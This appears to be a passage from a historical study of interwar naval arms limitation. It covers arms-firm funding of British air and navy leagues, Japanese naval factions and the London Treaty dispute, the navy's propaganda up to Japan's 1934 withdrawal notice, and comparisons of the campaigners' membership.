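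The Air League had much closer ties to industry than the Navy League did. When it was about to appoint P. R. C. Groves as secretary general, the aircraft manufacturer Frederick Handley Page offered it £5,000 a year for two years, provided that Groves had a free hand, and insisted that the offer put no conditions on the league's policy. The executive accepted, but someone, almost certainly its one dissenting member, gave the story to *The Times*, and Handley Page withdrew the offer the next day. Noel-Baker treated the offer as an attempt to buy £10,000 worth of public opinion in favour of more military aircraft.

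Another manufacturer, Sir John Siddeley, helped pay the salary of Groves's more forceful successor, J. A. Chamier, a former technical director in the Vickers-Supermarine group. This is the clearest British case of an arms firm paying for something that affected a league's policy, but the Air League had turned against air disarmament before Chamier arrived, so Siddeley's money strengthened a change already under way. The league had also tried to distance itself from manufacturers in 1932, when it asked four members of its executive with close ties to the industry to resign.

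The Navy League was more cautious. Sir Charles Craven, chairman of Vickers, told the Royal Commission that the league had refused his firm's subscriptions. Lord Lloyd said that nobody must be able to justly accuse the league of living on arms money. He then discovered that it had been receiving money from Vickers and from Craven himself. He told the executive that he had never been so badly let down in his career. At the same meeting, the executive decided to return a £100 cheque from Imperial Chemical Industries because the company made armaments.

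Despite its scruples, the league accepted money from Vickers for the Sea Cadets, and Lloyd asked Craven for more. It also borrowed the firm's lantern slides for lectures and ran arms manufacturers' advertisements in its journal. Some prominent members were also company directors. Lord Sydenham sat on the board of Armstrong Whitworth, Patrick Hannon became a director of Birmingham Small Arms in 1925, and Leo Amery joined the board of the warship builder Cammell Laird in 1933. Hannon and Amery had supported a large navy long before they took these posts, so their directorships are poor evidence that the firms bought their opinions.

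The biggest known gift to the league's political campaign was £10,000 from Lady Houston. It was worth nearly $50,000, about as much as the three American firms had paid Shearer in all. She was a political donor with no arms firm that stood to profit, so not every large donation to a navy league was arms money.

The Royal Commission worried that arms firms were using societies such as the Air League to press indirectly for larger armaments, but in Thompson's view it proposed no concrete action against the manufacturers. Noel-Baker wanted the Air League to publish its donors and cut its ties with the industry. His suspicion was reasonable, because the league had received generous donations without naming the donors. The historian Alfred Vagts later wrote that industry heavily subsidised such air societies. Thompson replies that the Air League and the Navy League were both often short of money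 and sometimes refused subscriptions, and concludes that neither was simply a mouthpiece for arms firms. His conclusion is better supported for the Navy League than for the Air League.

### What the money bought

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Purpose or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three American shipbuilders | Shearer | $25,000, 1927 | Attending the Geneva conference |
| The same firms | Shearer | $46,750 to $51,230 in total | Geneva and other work |
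| Hearst | Shearer | $5,000, 1929 | Purpose unclear |
| American shipbuilders | Lobbying campaign | $143,000 | Merchant Marine Act of 1928 |
| Handley Page | Air League | £10,000 over two years | Offered, then withdrawn |
| Imperial Chemical Industries | Navy League (British) | £100 | Returned |
| Vickers | Navy League (British) | Not stated | Received without Lloyd's knowledge |
| Lady Houston | Navy League (British) | £10,000 | Political campaign |

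Shearer's employers got a well-connected publicist who gave reporters tables they could use and concealed who was paying him, but his work probably did not cause the Geneva conference to fail. By Coolidge's account, the British demand for cruiser tonnage exceeded the highest American proposal by at least 125,000 tons, and lobbyists for American shipyards had not set the British figure.

*Inside the Geneva Naval Arms Control Conference* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) traces the conference's collapse to a quarrel inside the British government. Earl Beatty, the head of the navy, insisted on British superiority in cruisers. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, had lost a fight with the Admiralty two years earlier and did not want to be blamed for another crisis. In this account, he backed Beatty's demand and so steered the conference towards failure. Churchill's motives are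 open to argument, but the Admiralty's demand would have been a serious obstacle in any case.

Bridgeman's complaint is the best reason to think that Shearer mattered. If American readers believed that Britain was refusing them parity, their government would have found it harder to compromise. But Gibson and Jones heard the British position directly and kept away from Shearer. He may have made the argument at Geneva more bitter, but the conference would probably have failed even without him.

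The shipbuilders may also have had less at stake than Nye supposed. Coolidge's figures imply that, excluding ships that were nearly obsolete, the United States had 18 cruisers built or on order. Even at the maximum of 10,000 tons each, they would have totalled 180,000 tons, well below the lowest limit the Americans proposed, 250,000 tons. Unless the powers had also agreed to stop building, a treaty on those terms would probably have let the yards finish their existing contracts, so the firms had more reason to worry about later orders.

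Shearer also claimed to have influenced the Cruiser Act of 1929. The cable report *American Shipbuilders* describes a letter he wrote that March to the president of Newport News, saying that a secret British document he had obtained had affected the bill's progress in the Senate. He was writing to a client from whom he wanted money. The bill passed the Senate so easily that it would probably have passed without Shearer's document.

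The committee had better evidence of an effect in a smaller case. The president of Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, spread an alarmist story about Japan through a friendly newspaper syndicate, and a senator and representatives from Maine then took up an appropriation bill in 1932. But these legislators already had good reason to want work for the shipyard.

The "merchants of death" thesis also holds only if arms firms depended on war. The Senate Munitions Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that almost none of the American arms firms made only military goods. Many of the largest suppliers, such as General Electric and General Motors, sold mainly to civilians. Naval orders mattered more to the big shipyards, so the evidence against them is stronger.

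Once the shipbuilders' payments to Shearer became public, they helped supporters of naval limitation. In September 1929 Hoover used the scandal to warn shipbuilders not to interfere with his negotiations. Opponents of the London Treaty had to make their case the next summer, after months of newspaper stories about a secretly paid big-navy lobbyist. There is no evidence that this changed any senator's vote.

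## How did Japanese opponents of limitation lose in 1930 and win by 1934?

The American Senate approved the London Treaty by a wide margin, and the British government did not need a vote. Japanese opponents had better means of stopping it, because some of them ran the navy's war planning and could report to the emperor without going through the cabinet. They still lost, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. Four years later another Japanese government gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty. By then the navy had retired most of the officers who had gotten the London terms accepted.

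### Two factions in one navy

Historians call the officers who accepted the naval treaties the treaty faction and those who opposed them the fleet faction, though neither was a formal body. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* places Navy Minister Takarabe Takeshi, his vice minister Yamanashi Katsunoshin, and the senior admirals Saitō Makoto and Okada Keisuke on the treaty side in 1930. Their opponents were Katō Kanji, chief of the naval general staff; his deputy, Suetsugu Nobumasa; and Tōgō Heihachirō, who had destroyed the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905.

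The usual account traces the split to the Washington conference, where Katō Kanji, then a naval adviser, objected to the terms that his chief, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted. Ōta (太田) argues in *「大角人事」再考*, a study of the navy's personnel changes in the 1930s, that the two men disagreed about who should set the standard for naval policy. Katō Tomosaburō thought the navy should work within the policy of the government of the day. He expected civilians to become navy ministers before long and wanted an organisation closer to the British one. Katō Kanji judged every proposal by the Imperial Defence Policy, a secret plan approved by the emperor, under which the United States had been the navy's hypothetical enemy since 1907.

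The disagreement did not become an open dispute in 1922, partly because the services drew up a new defence policy the next year to match the Washington terms. The London terms of 1930 conflicted with that policy, and Katō Kanji was by then chief of staff. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes a decade that looked calm from outside while officers, particularly on the naval general staff, increasingly opposed the Navy Ministry's limitation policy.

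Officers' careers reinforced the division. Ōta calculates that the eight men who served as navy minister between 1912 and 1936 had previously spent an average of six years and five months in ministry posts, but only two years and three months on the general staff. The ministry also controlled appointments, so an officer of the fleet faction could lead the general staff and still have little say over who held the navy's other important posts.

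Officers of the treaty faction did not oppose a strong navy. Kobayashi Seizō, who succeeded Yamanashi as vice minister in 1930, argued that a building race during a depression would exhaust the country and leave Japan looking like a skeleton in armour. He also thought that war plans should change with circumstances, so a treaty figure below the planned one did not prove that the country was in danger.

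### The coalition against the London Treaty

The opponents worked in different institutions, and few of them could do much alone.

| Opponents in 1930 | What they could do | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Naval general staff, under Katō Kanji and Suetsugu | Object to the size of the fleet and report directly to the emperor | No vote in the cabinet and no control of appointments |
| Admiral Tōgō | Lend his prestige and put pressure on other admirals | No power to decide the matter |
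| The Seiyūkai, the main opposition party, led by Inukai Tsuyoshi | Attack the cabinet in the Diet | A minority of seats |
| Hostile members of the Privy Council | Delay the treaty or advise the emperor against it | The cabinet's standing with the emperor's other advisers |
| Civilian nationalist societies | Hold meetings, publish, threaten and use violence | No official position |

The army had reason to sympathise, since the principle that protected the naval staff from the cabinet also protected the army's general staff. But the navy's cruisers and the army's divisions competed for the same money. Tsuchida's *日露戦後の海軍拡張運動について* (2002), an article on the naval expansion movement after the Russo-Japanese War, describes how the two services had fought over a limited budget since 1905.

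The Imperial Reservist Association, which the army founded in 1910, is one of two large membership bodies that seem at first to belong on this list. Tanaka Giichi, a staff officer and later prime minister, led its creation. *Planning for War*, an article on the army's elite staff officers, describes it as a grassroots organisation meant to help mobilise men in wartime. Tanaka also feared that labour unions and Western ideas were separating civilians from the army, and he wanted the association to spread obedience, frugality and loyalty to the emperor. By the 1930s it had some three million members in 14,000 branches, which reached practically every community. About half the members had never served.

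The navy joined the association in 1914 but had little influence in it. The army filled its ranks through conscription and returned men to villages all over the country, while the navy relied mainly on volunteers and concentrated its bases in a few ports. *一九三〇年代における海軍の宣伝と国民的組織整備構想* (Tsuchida 土田, 2006), a study of naval propaganda in the 1930s, argues that the association was for these reasons an army organisation in practice.

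The other body was Kaigun Kyōkai, Japan's navy league. Journalists, retired naval officers, businessmen, officials and members of the House of Peers founded it in 1917 on the model of the Western leagues. They admired the big-navy writings of Vice-Admiral Satō Tetsutarō and wanted the government to build the "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The founders first intended a mass organisation, but the plan was dropped because the ships seemed assured before the league was established and the naval authorities worried that they could not control a very large society. The Washington Treaty then cancelled the eight-eight fleet and left the league without its main purpose.

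The league survived by arranging visits to warships, running Navy Day events and publishing research on shipping. Its membership grew from 4,457 in 1926 to 9,652 in 1930, then fell to 9,456 in 1931. It had thirteen branches, two of them in China and Manchuria. Its board included retired admirals, executives from Nippon Oil and Mitsui, and a former chairman of Mitsubishi's shipbuilding firm. The league's connection to shipbuilding was therefore open, but this does not show what the firms wanted from it in 1930.

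Neither the organized reservists nor the navy league seems to have done much against the London Treaty. In *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, Kawada (2004) lists the participants in the struggle as the cabinet, the Foreign Ministry, the navy, the parties, the Privy Council, the House of Peers, the army and civilian right-wingers, but not the reservists or the navy league. Individual reservists may well have attended protest meetings, and some retired officers certainly campaigned. But Tsuchida found that the navy later regarded its 1930 propaganda as a failure and envied the army its reservists.

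### From the election to the signing

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi led the Minseitō, the more liberal of the two main parties, and promised cheaper government and better relations with other powers. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, his cabinet settled its negotiating position on 26 November 1929. Japan would ask for 70 per cent of American tonnage in auxiliary ships overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The navy called these the Three Principles. Once the public knew of them, an agreement that fell short on any of them would look like a defeat.

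Hamaguchi dissolved the lower house of the Diet in January 1930 and won the election of 20 February with 273 of the 466 seats. The campaign was mainly about economic policy, so the result did not show what voters thought of cruiser limits. But it meant that the Seiyūkai, with 174 seats, could no longer bring the government down by a vote.

At the London conference, the Americans refused to let Japan have 70 per cent of their strength in heavy cruisers. In March, Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, worked out a compromise. Japan would accept a formal ratio of about 60 per cent, but the United States would delay its last three heavy cruisers so that Japan kept roughly 70 per cent of American strength until the next conference. Japan fell just short of its target for total auxiliary tonnage and received less submarine tonnage than it wanted. The civilians in the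 delegation were ready to accept, but its naval specialists held to the Three Principles and told the staff in Tokyo so.

The cabinet approved the compromise on 1 April. Takarabe was in London, so Hamaguchi was acting navy minister. Yamanashi attended and stated the navy's objections but had no vote. Prime Minister Hara had also taken charge of the navy ministry during the Washington conference, but he had not faced a comparable decision about the fleet.

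Katō Kanji saw the emperor the next day and reported his opposition to the American proposal. His conclusion was narrower than the later outcry suggests. As Ōta quotes the report, Katō said the terms would require changes to the fleet strength and defence policy set in 1923, not that they would make national defence impossible. It mattered greatly to him that the emperor had approved the 1923 plans, though a supporter of the treaty could reply that governments change plans all the time.

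### The right of supreme command

Japan's delegates signed the treaty on 22 April. Its opponents then shifted their objections from the tonnage to how the cabinet had decided it.

The constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy in one article and the power to fix their peacetime size in the next. Everyone agreed that the chiefs of staff, not the cabinet, advised him on operations. It was less clear who should advise him on the size of the fleet, which affected both war plans and the budget. Hamaguchi's supporters, including the constitutional lawyer Minobe Tatsukichi, held that ministers could advise him on it after listening to the navy. Katō and his allies held that the chief of staff had to agree. They said the cabinet had infringed the right of supreme command by sending the reply to London over his objection.

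The dispute was over facts as well as law. According to the National Diet Library's account, Katō was thought to have accepted the compromise at one stage, and Okada, the go-between, had tried to find wording both sides could accept. If Katō had acquiesced, the charge against the cabinet was much weaker, but if he had objected throughout, the cabinet had done something new, whether or not it was lawful.

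The Seiyūkai took up the charge when the Diet met. This was a strange position for a party whose power depended on elected cabinets, since a naval staff veto over treaties would have bound a Seiyūkai government too. Its leaders had lost an election two months before and evidently thought the opportunity worth the risk. *JAPAN AND NAVAL PACT* (1930), a cable of 1 May printed in the Taranaki Daily News, called the cabinet's independence the most important step in breaking the "political domination of the navy and army" and reported that influential progressives throughout the country were supporting the prime minister.

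Kawada argues that Hamaguchi and Katō disagreed about relations with the United States, policy in China, and the role Japan should play in the international community, as well as about budgets and ships. This helps explain why technical concessions, such as the American promise to delay three cruisers, did not win the opponents over.

Takarabe came home to a navy he could not manage. He was the son-in-law of Yamamoto Gonnohyōe, a former prime minister who had dominated the navy a generation earlier, and many officers thought he had risen too fast. Yamaguchi (山口) describes an older grievance in *大正期における海相財部彪と機関科士官の待遇問題*. Six years before the conference, Takarabe had improved the position of engineering officers, hoping to win their support, but he failed to win it and offended the line officers, who commanded the ships.

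### Why the treaty survived in 1930

In June the ministry moved both Suetsugu and Yamanashi from their posts, and Katō resigned. Taniguchi Naomi, an admiral who had spent most of his career in the ministry, succeeded Katō as chief of staff. In July the navy's senior councillors, Tōgō among them, reported to the emperor that the treaty left gaps in the country's defences but that other measures could reduce them. The government could now say that the navy had accepted the result.

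The Privy Council was the last body that could block the treaty. Its president, Kuratomi Yūzaburō, left a detailed record of how councillors questioned Takarabe about the supreme command. The council's hostile examining committee asked to see the military councillors' July report, which Hamaguchi refused to hand over. He was prepared to fight the council in public, and most of the large newspapers supported him. In September the committee gave way and recommended approval. The full council and the cabinet approved the treaty on 1 October, the emperor sanctioned it the same day, and Japan ratified it on 2 October.

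Hamaguchi had a new majority in the Diet and the backing of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the emperor on the choice of prime ministers. The National Diet Library's account gives weight to both Saionji and public opinion. Press support for the treaty suggests that any campaign against it would have been difficult, and its opponents lacked the means to run a large one. The naval staff had prestige and access but no mass organisation. Kaigun Kyōkai had fewer than ten thousand members, and they might not have sided with Katō, since Saitō, the best-known admiral among its honorary members, supported the treaty.

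The opponents did gain something. *Katō’s final years*, a chapter on Katō's career after the treaty, describes how the navy, including Taniguchi, set out to hold the cabinet to its promises about a supplementary budget to make up for the treaty's "defects". The cabinet had made these promises before the final instructions went to London. Taniguchi's part shows how far the two factions overlapped, since an admiral could accept limits on cruisers and still want more aircraft and other weapons that the treaty did not limit.

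On 14 November 1930 Sagoya Tomeo, a young member of a nationalist society, shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station. One reason he gave was the infringement of the supreme command. The shooting did not affect the treaty, which Japan had already ratified, but it removed the politician who had been willing to defy both the staff and the Privy Council. Hamaguchi never recovered his health, resigned in April 1931 and died in August.

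### Manchuria and the murder of Inukai

In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in Manchuria, staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to occupy the region. The cabinet in Tokyo failed to stop them. Many Japanese approved of the conquest, but the League of Nations and the United States disapproved. This made it easier for the naval staff to explain the possibility of war with America. The army also used reservists to spread its case through meetings across the country, which showed the navy what organised publicity could achieve. Tsuchida dates the reservists' large part in defence propaganda to this campaign, more than a year after the London Treaty.

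The Minseitō government fell in December 1931. Inukai became prime minister and called an election, which the Seiyūkai won in February 1932 with about 300 seats. The depression was the main reason, but the voters had defeated the party that made the treaty.

During the election campaign, members of a group that newspapers called the Blood Brotherhood shot and killed Inoue Junnosuke, who had carried out the spending cuts as Hamaguchi's finance minister. In March they killed Dan Takuma, the head of Mitsui. Young naval officers had been in contact with the group and planned a larger attack. On 15 May 1932 several of them and some army cadets entered the prime minister's residence and shot Inukai dead.

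The officers who killed Inukai hated party politicians and big business, and blamed both for rural misery. They did not kill him for supporting the London Treaty, since he had attacked Hamaguchi over the supreme command two years earlier. But the treaty had helped radicalize some of them, and they returned to it at their trial. The same officers had learned to despise elected governments from the charge that Hamaguchi had wronged the emperor, which Inukai's party had helped to spread.

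The trials of 1933 gave the killers a public platform, and newspapers reported their speeches at length. Sympathisers sent the courts appeals for mercy, some of them signed in blood. Published totals vary, but they run to hundreds of thousands of signatures. Many people seem to have regretted the murder and still accepted that the motive was pure. In September a naval prosecutor asked for three death sentences. Katō Kanji then sent the chief of staff, through the vice chief, an account of the 1930 dispute and a copy of his old letter of resignation. Ōta considers this partly an attempt to help the defendants, since their case was close to judgment. The chief told Katō not to meddle, and Katō grudgingly agreed. In November the court martial sentenced the leaders to fifteen years in prison, and none was executed.

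The murder ended party cabinets. The Seiyūkai never formed another government, according to *非政党内閣期の中島知久平*, a study of one of the party's later leaders (豊田 [Toyoda], 2025). Saionji turned instead to Saitō Makoto as prime minister, and Okada Keisuke succeeded Saitō in July 1934. Both were retired admirals from the treaty faction, moderate enough for the court and senior enough, it was hoped, to keep the services in order.

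### The removal of the treaty faction

Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, an admiral and member of the imperial family, became chief of the naval general staff in 1932. In 1933 the staff demanded new regulations that would shift authority to it from the navy ministry. Terashima Ken, head of the ministry's naval affairs bureau, and his subordinate Inoue Shigeyoshi resisted to the end, but the minister, Ōsumi Mineo, gave in. Between March 1933 and December 1934 Ōsumi retired a series of officers from the ministry's side of the navy.

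| Officer | Connection with limitation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yamanashi Katsunoshin | Vice minister during the London conference | Retired March 1933, aged 55, a year after becoming a full admiral |
| Taniguchi Naomi | Replaced Katō as chief of staff in 1930 | Retired September 1933 |
| Sakonji Seizō | Chief naval aide to the delegates at London | Lost his command in late 1933; retired March 1934 |
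| Terashima Ken | Opposed the staff's new powers in 1933 | Moved to the training squadron, removed after 18 days; retired April 1934 |
| Hori Teikichi | Head of the naval affairs bureau in 1930 | Retired 15 December 1934 |
| Sakano Tsuneyoshi | Naval attaché in Washington, 1927–31 | Retired 15 December 1934 |

Officially, Hori was retired for showing too little fighting spirit when his ships bombarded forts near Shanghai in 1932. Ōta thinks the real reason was that Hori was likely to become navy minister and could have used his control of appointments to bring his colleagues back.

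Sakano took charge of the navy's publicity department in 1934 and told reporters that the navy took no part in politics and would not oppose a cabinet under General Ugaki Kazushige, whom hardliners disliked. Some reporters in the ministry's press club turned the statement against him, with encouragement from Sekine Gunpei, a captain in his own department. Four senior ministry officials asked Ōsumi to keep Sakano, but he lost the post within about a month.

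Katō and Suetsugu were involved in some of these cases. Katō noted in his diary in August 1933 that the "disposal" of Taniguchi and Sakonji had been settled. But Fushimi probably had more influence. Iwamura Kiyokazu, the ministry's senior adjutant, recorded that the prince had been furious at Terashima's manner in an argument over the new regulations, and that Ōsumi saw no way to save Terashima. As chief of staff, Fushimi had no formal authority over appointments, but Kobayashi complained that the minister was too weak and did whatever His Highness said.

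Ōta rejects the common view that the fleet faction simply took over. Suetsugu received command of the Combined Fleet, but Katō's friends held hardly any of the central posts, and the navy later retired their group as well. In June 1934 the navy's senior councillors were still divided on the coming conference, with Katō and Suetsugu taking a hard line and Kobayashi and Nomura Kichisaburō a moderate one. Someone leaked the discussion to officers at the Sasebo base, which exposed the moderates. Later that month captains in Suetsugu's own fleet signed a demand for tougher terms, and he forwarded it. Fushimi began to lose confidence in both Katō and Suetsugu. Their 1930 aims nonetheless became the navy's policy. Iwamura wrote in despair that the navy had thrown out its ablest people and had no one left who could think ahead.

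### The navy finds a public

The naval staff had learned in 1930 that access to the emperor was not enough to stop naval limitation. After the invasion of Manchuria, the navy decided to build Kaigun Kyōkai, a society it had once preferred to keep small, into an organisation that could do for it what the reservists did for the army.

In March 1932 the league made Saitō its president, breaking its rule that a naval officer should not hold the position. He became prime minister two months later and kept the presidency. An executive of the league recalled that hardly anyone had known it existed, and that requests for its support now poured in. The league then created a branch in almost every prefecture, with the governor as head and the prefecture's chief education official as deputy. It also introduced a membership costing one yen a year, when the cheapest had been three yen a year for twenty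 years.

| Fiscal year | Members at the end of the year | Lectures and discussion meetings | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 10,718 | | |
| 1933 | 32,059 | 352 | Over 250,000 |
| 1934 | 75,816 | 1,054 | Over 600,000 |
| 1935 | 161,006 | 684 | Over 420,000 |
| 1936 | 180,716 | 573 | 416,000 |

These are the league's own figures, by Japanese fiscal year (April to March). They show how fast the league grew but not how many joined from conviction. A villager whose governor headed the branch may have paid the one yen to stay on good terms with the authorities.

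The navy paid for much of this. It gave the league 25,000 yen in 1933, when the league's original budget was 27,500 yen, and another 25,000 in September 1934. A Navy Ministry notice of May 1933 set out how to use the league and the Yūshūkai, a society of retired naval officers. The ministry would supply material to the league and to the Yūshūkai's journal, and send the league speakers on request. The Yūshūkai would provide speakers from its own members, train them to run the league's branches, and cultivate good relations with the army's local offices and the reservists. This is the clearest sign that the navy wanted the reservists' help, and it dates from three years after the London Treaty. The reservists' best-known political campaign came later still, in the attack of about 1935 on Minobe's theory that the emperor was an organ of the state. The University of Virginia Law Library's *Patriotic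 Organizations* (1947), a paper from the files of the Tokyo war crimes trial, dates their rise to prominence to that constitutional battle.

The main theme of the navy's publicity was the "crisis of 1935–36". In April 1933 Ōsumi told the assembled governors that in 1935 Japan's departure from the League of Nations would take effect and the powers would meet again to discuss naval limits, and that the Washington Treaty could expire in 1936. The dates were real, but whether they amounted to a crisis depended largely on what Japan did, since nobody was obliging it to leave the treaty. In its July 1933 appeal for members, the navy league warned of an economic blockade and of threats to Japan's Pacific islands, and blamed the nation's past failures in naval negotiations on "the people's indifference".

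*Return to great power competition* (2022) traces the navy's publicity throughout the period of limitation. After the Washington Conference, well-connected journalists had argued the two factions' cases for them. The navy lost control of that debate after 1930 and tried to regain it from mid-1933, when the ministry's publicity office began issuing large numbers of pamphlets under the navy's own name. The league distributed about 65,000 of them in each of the next two fiscal years.

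Not all speakers sounded like Katō. On 10 November 1934 Nomura, one of the moderates of June, lectured in Tokyo on the "emergency" and national defence. According to the summary in Miwa (三輪, 2014), *野村吉三郎「非常時と我が国防」*, Nomura described Japan as a "stabilising factor" in the East and argued that Britain did not want it to act there as it pleased. Listeners would have heard a respected admiral argue calmly for naval strength, with no sign that the navy had been divided a few months earlier.

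### The notice of withdrawal

On 7 September 1934 the cabinet set its terms for the next conference. Japan would ask for the same upper limit for all the powers instead of ratios, and for deep cuts in offensive ships. It would give notice by the end of the year to terminate the Washington Treaty, jointly with the other powers if possible. Tsuchida considers these terms almost entirely the navy's.

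The delegates in London also had instructions to explain that Japan's demands came from the "fervent desire" of its people. At home, the Foreign, Navy and Army Ministries set up a joint committee to guide that desire and sustain it until the conference ended. The navy wanted a united public so that it could insist on its terms. The Foreign Ministry hoped to persuade the other powers that the government still believed in cooperation and was only responding to its people.

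On 15 October Kaigun Kyōkai passed a resolution demanding equality of armaments, a common upper limit and prompt notice to end the Washington Treaty, all of which the cabinet had decided on five weeks before. It telegraphed the text to Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the naval delegate, and sent English translations to the navy leagues of the United States, Britain, France and Italy. It then held lectures on disarmament around the country. For the full conference in 1935 it gave branch leaders secret guidance, which warned them not to copy the supplied text word for word, so that nobody would notice the same phrases in different places.

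The other powers refused Japan's terms and would not join it in ending the treaty. The talks adjourned on 20 December, and Japan gave notice alone on 29 December.

### Persuasion, institutional power and violence

The propaganda campaign is unlikely to have decided the cabinet's policy. The historian Stephen Pelz, however, called the navy's propaganda the decisive element in ending the treaties. Tsuchida, who quotes him, similarly argues that the navy was already making a policy of cooperation hard to maintain and that aroused opinion drove the government into a corner. The scale of the campaign supports them, but the order of events suggests it had a smaller role. The league had 32,000 members in March 1934, and its national lecture tour on disarmament followed the cabinet's September decision. By the autumn, ministries were organising the opinion that their delegates were citing abroad.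 The earlier meetings and pamphlets probably made it harder for any politician to defend the ratios, and the later campaign probably made it harder for the government to back down.

Violence influenced naval policy less directly than it might appear. Hamaguchi was shot too late to stop the 1930 treaty, and Inukai had opposed it. A Seiyūkai cabinet might have ended the Washington Treaty even without any assassinations. But a party cabinet with a majority could have bargained with the navy over the cost of an arms race, as Hamaguchi had. The cabinets after May 1932 had no party majority of their own, and their members knew that Inukai had been murdered. It is impossible to tell how much fear of assassination affected any particular vote in September 1934.

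Institutional power best explains why the opponents lost in 1930 and won by 1934. In 1930 the navy ministry was run by men who would carry out a cabinet decision that the staff disliked, and the prime minister was ready to overrule the staff and had an admiral to send in its place. By 1934 the staff had wider authority and was headed by Prince Fushimi, and the navy minister, Ōsumi, deferred to him. Katō had little to do with the final decision, and his standing with Fushimi was falling. Manchuria had also changed many officers' view of the fleet's purpose, so some would have wanted to leave the treaty even if Ōsumi had not retired anyone.

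The prime minister who gave notice was Okada, who had spent the spring of 1930 coaxing the navy into accepting the London compromise.

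## How evenly matched were the two sides in members, money and public support?

Like Japan's delegates in 1934, British and American campaigners claimed to speak for the public. The clearest comparison of membership comes from Britain, where the League of Nations Union (LNU) had over 400,000 members at its peak in 1931. The Navy League had nearly 125,000 in 1914, but it lost members and branches in the quarrels of the early 1920s. Even at its 1914 size, it would have had less than a third as many members as the LNU.

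The gap was probably wider than that. Thompson accepts in *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* that neither the Navy League nor the Air League attracted a large membership between the wars. He gives no interwar total for the Navy League, though its annual reports survive at the National Maritime Museum. The Air League was reluctant to publish its membership figures but seems never to have had more than 8,000. If the Navy League kept half its 1914 membership, the LNU would have outnumbered it by more than six to one.

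American and Japanese figures are much patchier. A cell marked "not researched" in this table may well have an answer in the archives.

| Measure | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying members, limitation side | LNU: over 400,000 in 1931 | National totals not researched; Nielsen traced 12 members of the Women's International League in Sioux City, 1926 | Not researched |
| Paying members, big-navy side | *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*: Navy League nearly 125,000 in 1914, Air League never above about 8,000; no interwar Navy League total found | National totals not researched; Nielsen gives 1,600 for the Sioux City Legion post, 1926 | Navy league's own count: 9,652 in 1930 |
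| Affiliated members | No national total found | Erickson: patriotic societies representing over a million women; peace side not researched | Reservist Association: some three million by the 1930s; limitation side not researched |
| Annual income | No totals found for either side | *Time*: $30,000 for the Navy League, 1931; others not researched | Navy league's own figures: budget of 27,500 yen in 1933, plus 25,000 yen from the navy; limitation side not researched |
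| Letters and petitions to government | No count found | Coolidge, 1928: letters from both sides, no count | Not researched |
| Press support | *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*: the *Daily Herald* and *Daily Worker* attacked the leagues; no full survey found | Hearst's papers wanted a larger navy; others not researched | Most large newspapers backed the government over the 1930 treaty |
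| Opinion polls | No regular national polls before 1937 | Regular national polls began in 1935; results not researched | Not researched |

### Why people belonged

A membership total is good evidence of support for a policy only if people joined because of that policy. Many American Legion members joined for other reasons. The Legion campaigned for veterans' benefits, and men in Sioux City could enjoy their post without caring about cruisers. In the table, the post outnumbers the local branch of the Women's International League by 133 to one, but the men who attacked the women's branch were mainly the post's officers and the people who ran its magazine. The two sides were probably much closer in the number of people who took an active part in the dispute.

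The comparison also leaves out most of the limitation side. The Women's International League was at the radical end of the peace movement, and a Sioux City resident could support a naval treaty without wanting to join it. Some treaty supporters presumably belonged to churches or to the League of Women Voters, which also worked on many other matters.

Japan's reservists are an even less reliable measure of support for a larger navy. The Imperial Reservist Association had three million members, over 300 times as many as the Japanese navy league, Kaigun Kyōkai, had in 1930. But they had enrolled through the army's local branches, and the association did little against the London Treaty. The navy league's 9,652 members are a better measure for the 1930 campaign, though some of them may have supported the treaty.

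Veterans were also not all on the big-navy side. A League of Nations Union (LNU) leaflet prints a resolution from the British Legion's annual conference of May 1928. The conference asked Legion members to give the LNU their "whole-hearted support" and wanted the Legion itself to help bring about the settlement of international disputes by arbitration. The LNU chose to publicise a resolution that flattered it, and many branches may not have acted on it. Still, the main British veterans' society had taken nearly the opposite position from its American counterpart, which was calling for more cruisers that November.

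### What LNU members believed

The LNU's membership total is a better measure of political opinion than the Legion's, since people joined the LNU out of concern for international affairs. But it does not measure opposition to a strong navy, because the LNU accepted the use of force and did not oppose rearmament. Thompson notes in *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* that some liberal internationalists were even enthusiastic about bombers. Almost 12 million adults voted in the LNU's Peace Ballot of 1934–35, and close to 7 million of them approved of using force to preserve peace.

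A member of the League of Nations Union (LNU) who wanted the League to stop aggressors might want a strong Royal Navy as well as a treaty. Thompson's *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* cites the historian Helen McCarthy's finding that only a small minority of British people were strict pacifists. The LNU's 400,000 members are good evidence of support for naval treaties, but much weaker evidence of how many Britons wanted a smaller fleet.

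In *The British People and the League of Nations*, McCarthy describes the League of Nations Union as preaching universal participation while middle-class branch officers and very rich patrons dominated its membership. The Navy League also wanted to attract all classes, but aristocrats and other members of the elite largely ran it.

In another fundraising leaflet, the League of Nations Union admitted that most people did not feel strongly enough about the League's importance to "spontaneously come forward in support of it". Its workers had to go out and recruit them, which cost money. Membership therefore partly reflected how many willing recruiters an organisation had. The rapid growth of Japan's navy league under prefectural governors is a clearer example of this.

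### Children and cadets

Navy leagues also recruited through schools. In 1922 a New Zealand newspaper report, *The Navy League*, described the country's "very large membership of school children". A later report, *Navy League's Work*, gave the school membership as 828 in one year. A child might have joined because a teacher suggested it, or to hear stories about Nelson. If branches or countries counted children differently, the league with the largest reported membership may not have had the most adult supporters.

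The Air League's maximum of about 8,000 members excludes 4,500 junior subscribers and the 20,000 boys in its cadet corps in the late 1930s. Including them would raise the total to about 32,500, four times as many, but would add no adults who had joined to campaign for more aircraft.

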